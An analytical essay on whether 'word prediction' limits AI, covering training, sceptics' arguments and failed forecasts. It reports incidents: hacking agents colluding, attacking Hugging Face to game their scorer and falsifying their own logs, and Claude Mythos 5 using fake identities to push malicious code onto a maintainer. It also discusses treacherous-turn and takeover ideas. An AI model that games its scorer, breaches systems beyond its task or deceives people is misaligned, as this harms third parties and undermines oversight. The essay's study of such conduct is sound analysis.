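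The argument behind the phrase dates from 2020, when Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and then takes one person's place. It manages small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is coming and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful answer because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning, which depends on connecting words to something outside language.

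Anyone can test the story's prediction. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got nonsense. Today's chatbots give sensible answers. One can still object that these chatbots don't know what a bear is, and that they answer well because they have read a great deal about bears, which the octopus had not. Because the claim includes the words "in principle", this objection will be available however good the answers get. Transformer calls the claim "more a philosophical definition than an empirical description", which seems right, since it could be true of a machine that did everything with words that a person can.

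Popular versions of the argument go further and treat the lack of meaning as a limit on what AI can do. Bender and Alex Hanna, in their book *The AI Con* (2025), call artificial intelligence a con to "line someone's pockets". Cory Doctorow, in a December 2025 speech mainly about jobs, said that AI is "just a word guessing program". In an extract that Willison (2025) reproduces, Doctorow says AI companies promise investors that a boss will fire a worker, keep half the salary and pay the other half to the AI company. He thinks the AI will do the work badly and bosses will buy it anyway. *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, a reply on the EA Forum, accepts his warning that people lose their skills when they rely on machines, but its author wishes Doctorow had looked into the technology as deeply as he looked into copyright law.

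### How a model learns

"Word guessing" is a fair description of the first stage of training. The model receives a piece of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's weights so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. The procedure measures the error with a quantity called the loss:

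loss = −ln(probability given to the true next token)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of 50 percent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 percent. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

What a model has to learn to predict well depends on the text. After "347 × 29 =" comes 10,063, and there are too many possible problems for the model to have seen them all, so the surest way to predict the answers is to learn to multiply. Researchers can check whether a model has learned something like this. In a 2022 study, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without the rules or a picture of the board. They found a record inside the network of which squares each player held, and when they altered that record, the model's predictions changed to match. A system that only predicts can therefore build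 an internal model of what its input describes, at least when the input describes a 64-square game board.

Later training changes what the model learns. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a problem, people or programs score them, and the procedure makes the high-scoring answers more likely. According to Transformer, the model is now trained to produce the response a person would prefer rather than the word that would appear next on the internet. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the scoring. The model still produces its answer one token at a time, but the most probable token is now the one most likely to lead to a reward. Freddie deBoer, a Marxist writer and fellow sceptic, comes closer to describing this than Doctorow does. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he writes that language models return strings "deemed algorithmically likely to satisfy written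 prompts", and a correct proof would satisfy a prompt that asks for one.

Reward also brings a problem of its own, because the procedure reinforces whatever scores well, and that can include fooling the scorer.

People who fear AI often reply to the parrot argument that the danger depends on what a system does, whatever its inner life. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes without understanding what a share is. The reply is good but incomplete, because Knight Capital's staff could stop the software, and a system with no grasp of the world might never manage the long, flexible plans that a takeover would require. The sceptics' view of meaning matters here as a prediction about ability, which can be tested against what AI systems have done.

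### The quarrel on the left

Transformer's 2026 essay on the left and AI criticizes left-wing intellectuals for treating the autocomplete view as settled. It quotes versions of the view from The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, and compares these intellectuals to conservatives who used to point out that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. That figure is correct but is a poor guide to how much the gas warms the planet. Likewise, "it only predicts the next word" may be correct but a poor guide to what a model can do.

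The essay puts much of the blame on a split among researchers. Those who expected rapid progress tended to leave universities for companies, which have the computers, so people who listen mainly to academics hear mainly from sceptics. It concedes that this split has probably also made the industry too optimistic.

It is less fair about jobs, where it finds a contradiction in the belief that bosses will replace workers with machines that can't do the work. Companies replaced many receptionists with telephone menus that callers hated, because the menus were cheap. Bender and Hanna's prediction that AI will make jobs worse without replacing them is consistent.

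Two readers objected to the essay for different reasons. One called it "deranged" and said the left had already made sober criticisms: the models can't tell correct information from incorrect, they create extra work, and companies built them from other people's work without consent or payment. The other, a historian, said humanities scholars worry less about whether chatbots work than about students who use them before learning to write. The historian thought colleagues who say ChatGPT gets everything wrong were just coping. The first reader repeats the view that the essay attacks, but the complaint about consent would hold even if the models understood everything.

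Branko Marcetic's article in Jacobin gives a practical reason for some scepticism. Exaggerating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is reliable, and people unfamiliar with it are then more likely to accept its mistakes.

By September 2026 The Nation, one of the magazines Transformer had criticized, was making a similar complaint. Its article *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* attacks progressives who dismissed that summer's reports of AI agents hacking other companies. When asked to debunk an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, Gebru answered that she hadn't spent decades on research to waste her time explaining that the Cookie Monster isn't real. But the break-in was real, and people wanted to know what it meant.

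### Seymour's thermostat

In his Jacobin essay, Seymour argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat does, an argument that doesn't depend on whether models understand language. He calls the model "just a fixed function" that runs whenever someone uses it, with nothing in it that persists or wants anything. He accepts that researchers can speak of its goals for convenience, taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "intentional stance", which means predicting how a thing will behave by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. But Seymour says that such a goal is only a regular pattern in the model's output and "not a real cause". He thinks Nick Bostrom's case for AI risk starts with a pattern that observers describe as a goal, then mistakenly treats that goal as a cause of things such as a drive for self-preservation.

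The thermostat is an awkward example for him because its setting is a cause. If someone turns the dial from 18 degrees to 22, the house gets warmer. But a thermostat has only one way to reach 22 degrees. If someone leaves a window open, it will run the boiler all night and never shut the window. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about machines that would find another way, such as shutting the window, and that is all they mean by "wanting". The Othello experiment also counts against a general claim that states ascribed to a model cause nothing, because changing a model's record of the board changed what the model did. But finding a goal inside a large model is much harder than finding a record of a board.

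A model can carry out a plan even though it is a fixed function. Its weights don't change during ordinary use, but its output can become part of its next input. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run programs, read the results and keep notes. Seymour says that language models can't hack anything and can only continue a sequence, which is why OpenAI had to connect its models to such software for its hacking test. That is true, but companies sell models connected to this software, and the resulting agents can work on a project for days.

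Seymour has a stronger case about lasting goals. An agent that spends a week trying to finish one task may have nothing left to pursue when the task ends. Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to rebel, requires the AI to keep and conceal the same aim across many different tasks. Ordinary goal-directed behavior doesn't show that AI systems do this, though Seymour's thermostat example doesn't rule it out.

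### Proofs

In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations for fluid flow. Seymour doubted the achievement. According to Internazionale, he objected that thousands of AI agents had worked from results by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved.

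Neither objection is much evidence about the machine's abilities. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on an earlier result by Ken Ribet, and nobody concludes from this that Wiles couldn't do mathematics. The Clay Institute must wait at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and it took more than seven years to reward Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. Buckmaster, Alpöge and the people who built the model all deserve credit, but a system that merely parroted text would have been no help.

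In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. That month, in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Scott Aaronson reported on AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step. A reader can accept the theorem and still think that the model understood nothing.

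In Prospect, Philip Ball argues that AI's real successes come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also considers AGI an arbitrary collection of skills that companies can measure and sell. AGI is loosely defined, but AI's successes are no longer confined to specialized systems. General-purpose language models now do mathematics, write software and find security flaws.

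The psychologist Steven Pinker believes that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and one of SneerClub's archived objections to AI risk was similar. In a 2026 open letter to Pinker, Scott Alexander cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on tests as different as grammar, trivia and software engineering. This suggests that engineers can raise many abilities together. It doesn't prove that intelligence is a single thing, because a company that spends more on a model usually improves its data and training for many subjects at once.

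Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well. A program can check a proof within hours, which makes it easy to reward good work. It's much harder to check quickly whether a military strategy or a plan to deceive a government would succeed. The proofs show that a word predictor can do hard intellectual work, but not that it would be good at taking power.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Seymour concluded that the models in the July 2026 break-in "did what they were instructed to do" and that "nothing went rogue". By then, a detailed account of the instructions had been public for three weeks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and the research group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

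OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each exercise required the agent to use one particular weakness in a program, with a warning that any other approach would fail. But an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the exercises were impossible to solve that way. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. Some found a way to contact one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They organized projects, assigned work to one another and persuaded some agents to risk failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something.

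The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on their message board at the height of the attack soon joined in. Wijk and colleagues write that the agents recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because it might help the group cheat. At least one agent refused, and a LessWrong commenter asked for its name so that people could honor it.

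Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The false entries they found were small tests, and, judging by their written reasoning, the agents meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

Seymour is right that OpenAI was careless and had loosened the models' restrictions to test their hacking. The agents may also have taken requests from other agents as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some situations. But the original instructions permitted one route, and the agents took another while recognizing that it wasn't allowed. If Seymour means that they did what their training had rewarded, he may well be correct. Alignment researchers worry about this because training can reward something other than what the instructions specify.

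The evidence has weaknesses. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents took part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes, and they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. One of them semi-seriously called the project a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigators couldn't question the other model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved, and OpenAI could remove private information from their report. These limits matter most for claims about what the agents were thinking. The messages are firmer evidence, because the investigators could trace nearly all of a random sample to the agents that wrote them.

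### Claude Mythos 5 and the maintainer

A second case came two weeks later, when the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing seven models on a simulated network, with access to the real internet and some safeguards switched off. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that an agent acted against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

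In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) reports the institute's view that this wasn't an escape, since the testers had allowed internet access. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, though errors in some of the instructions had made the task harder and encouraged more extreme attempts.

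The institute and Anthropic then replayed the incident to see what would change the behavior. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent. All four were language models, so the parrot argument can't explain the difference. The gap is also fairly good news, because it suggests a company can build a capable model that seldom behaves this way.

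When researchers edited the summary of events given to Mythos 5 to describe the target as a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate didn't fall. Asked separately, the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful, but it still attacked in the replays. In its reasoning, it tended to conclude wrongly that the target was simulated. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that it never falsely argued that a simulated target was real. The institute calls this "motivated reasoning", and Anthropic had already found biased reasoning in its own review of other incidents that September.

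The one-sided errors are the best evidence against Seymour's view that a model's goals cause nothing. Suppose that the model made 20 such mistakes and that each was equally likely to go either way. The chance that all 20 would favor continuing the task is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

The institute's figures are different, and the mistakes may not have been independent, since many came from replays of the same situation. But something in the model seems to bias its conclusions toward whatever lets it continue. That is a cause, whether or not anyone calls it a goal. It may only be a trained tendency to finish the task at hand, which would not answer Seymour's doubt about lasting goals.

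### Predictions with dates on them

Sceptics have often been wrong about what the next models could do. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He had noticed that the models of the time couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Scott Alexander said that larger models would get past this, and they did. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Neither Marcus nor Pinker speaks for the left, but N+1 does. In autumn 2025 it predicted that progress, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall", but much stronger models appeared within weeks.

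Alexander chose these examples, his opponents' worst forecasts, to win an argument, so they aren't a fair sample. Critics were right that the models would keep making things up, as one did about the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded. Their worst mistakes came from treating a current model's failure as a limit on all later models. In another post, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander recalls opponents saying that AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" find billions of dollars of computing power and build systems a thousand times larger, both of which companies then did.

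The rationalists have a poor early record. In 1998 the young Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if it came down to humanity or the machines, "I'm with Them", as Arc recounts. In 2001 his institute guessed that it would build an AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but it never did. He also expected the breakthrough to come from a few people who understood how minds work, rather than from companies training enormous networks on text. Geoffrey Hinton, who isn't a rationalist, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists.

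Later forecasts were better but not impressive. In a discussion that began in 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, gave 8 percent. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. A common way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and what happened, so that lower is better:

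Yudkowsky: (1 − 0.16)² ≈ 0.71

Christiano: (1 − 0.08)² ≈ 0.85

A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Yudkowsky came closer than Christiano, but both thought it probably wouldn't happen.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that the attack was "exactly what has been predicted". He is partly right. Rationalists had said for years that an AI pursuing a narrow aim would acquire access it wasn't supposed to have and interfere with the people or programs checking on it. The UK institute's December 2025 report said that none of the models it tested showed harmful or spontaneous behavior, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The institute was reporting test results, not making a forecast, and the results were out of date about seven months later.

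The attack fits the theory of the treacherous turn much less well. An AI that was waiting for its chance would have kept quiet, but these agents left tens of thousands of messages on a company's servers, where investigators could read them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had studied AI risk for years, but still titled her essay about the attack *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

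### From a break-in to extinction

Cotra wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the incidents of six months before. This was the impression of an experienced person who knew the evidence better than almost anyone, but nobody can measure how close an incident is to a takeover, and the second half might be much harder than the first. The agents got into one company's systems while trying to pass a test. They didn't gain control of money, factories or weapons, and activity on their message board declined as their runs ended and the attack produced little of use to them.

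These cases are not enough to establish the extinction argument. Systems that prove theorems and break into servers don't yet exceed people at nearly all mental work, and The Nation, though alarmed, says the agents showed no superhuman intelligence. A tendency to finish a task by forbidden means doesn't amount to a plan that carries over to the next task. Even an AI with superhuman abilities and lasting bad goals would have to defeat everyone trying to stop it.

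However, the autocomplete view is no longer reassuring. In 2023 it was reasonable to guess that a word predictor couldn't do original mathematics, or would do only what its instructions allowed, but both guesses turned out to be false. The claim that a word predictor can't form lasting goals could be correct, but it needs experimental evidence, because knowing that a system predicts words has so far been a poor guide to what it can do.

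Researchers could gather some of that evidence by giving the same model many unrelated tasks and checking whether it pursues any common aim across them. They could also test whether it would do serious harm to reach such an aim, in a setting where it believes the harm is real. Wijk and colleagues couldn't investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because that wasn't among the seven questions about the attack covered by their agreement with OpenAI.
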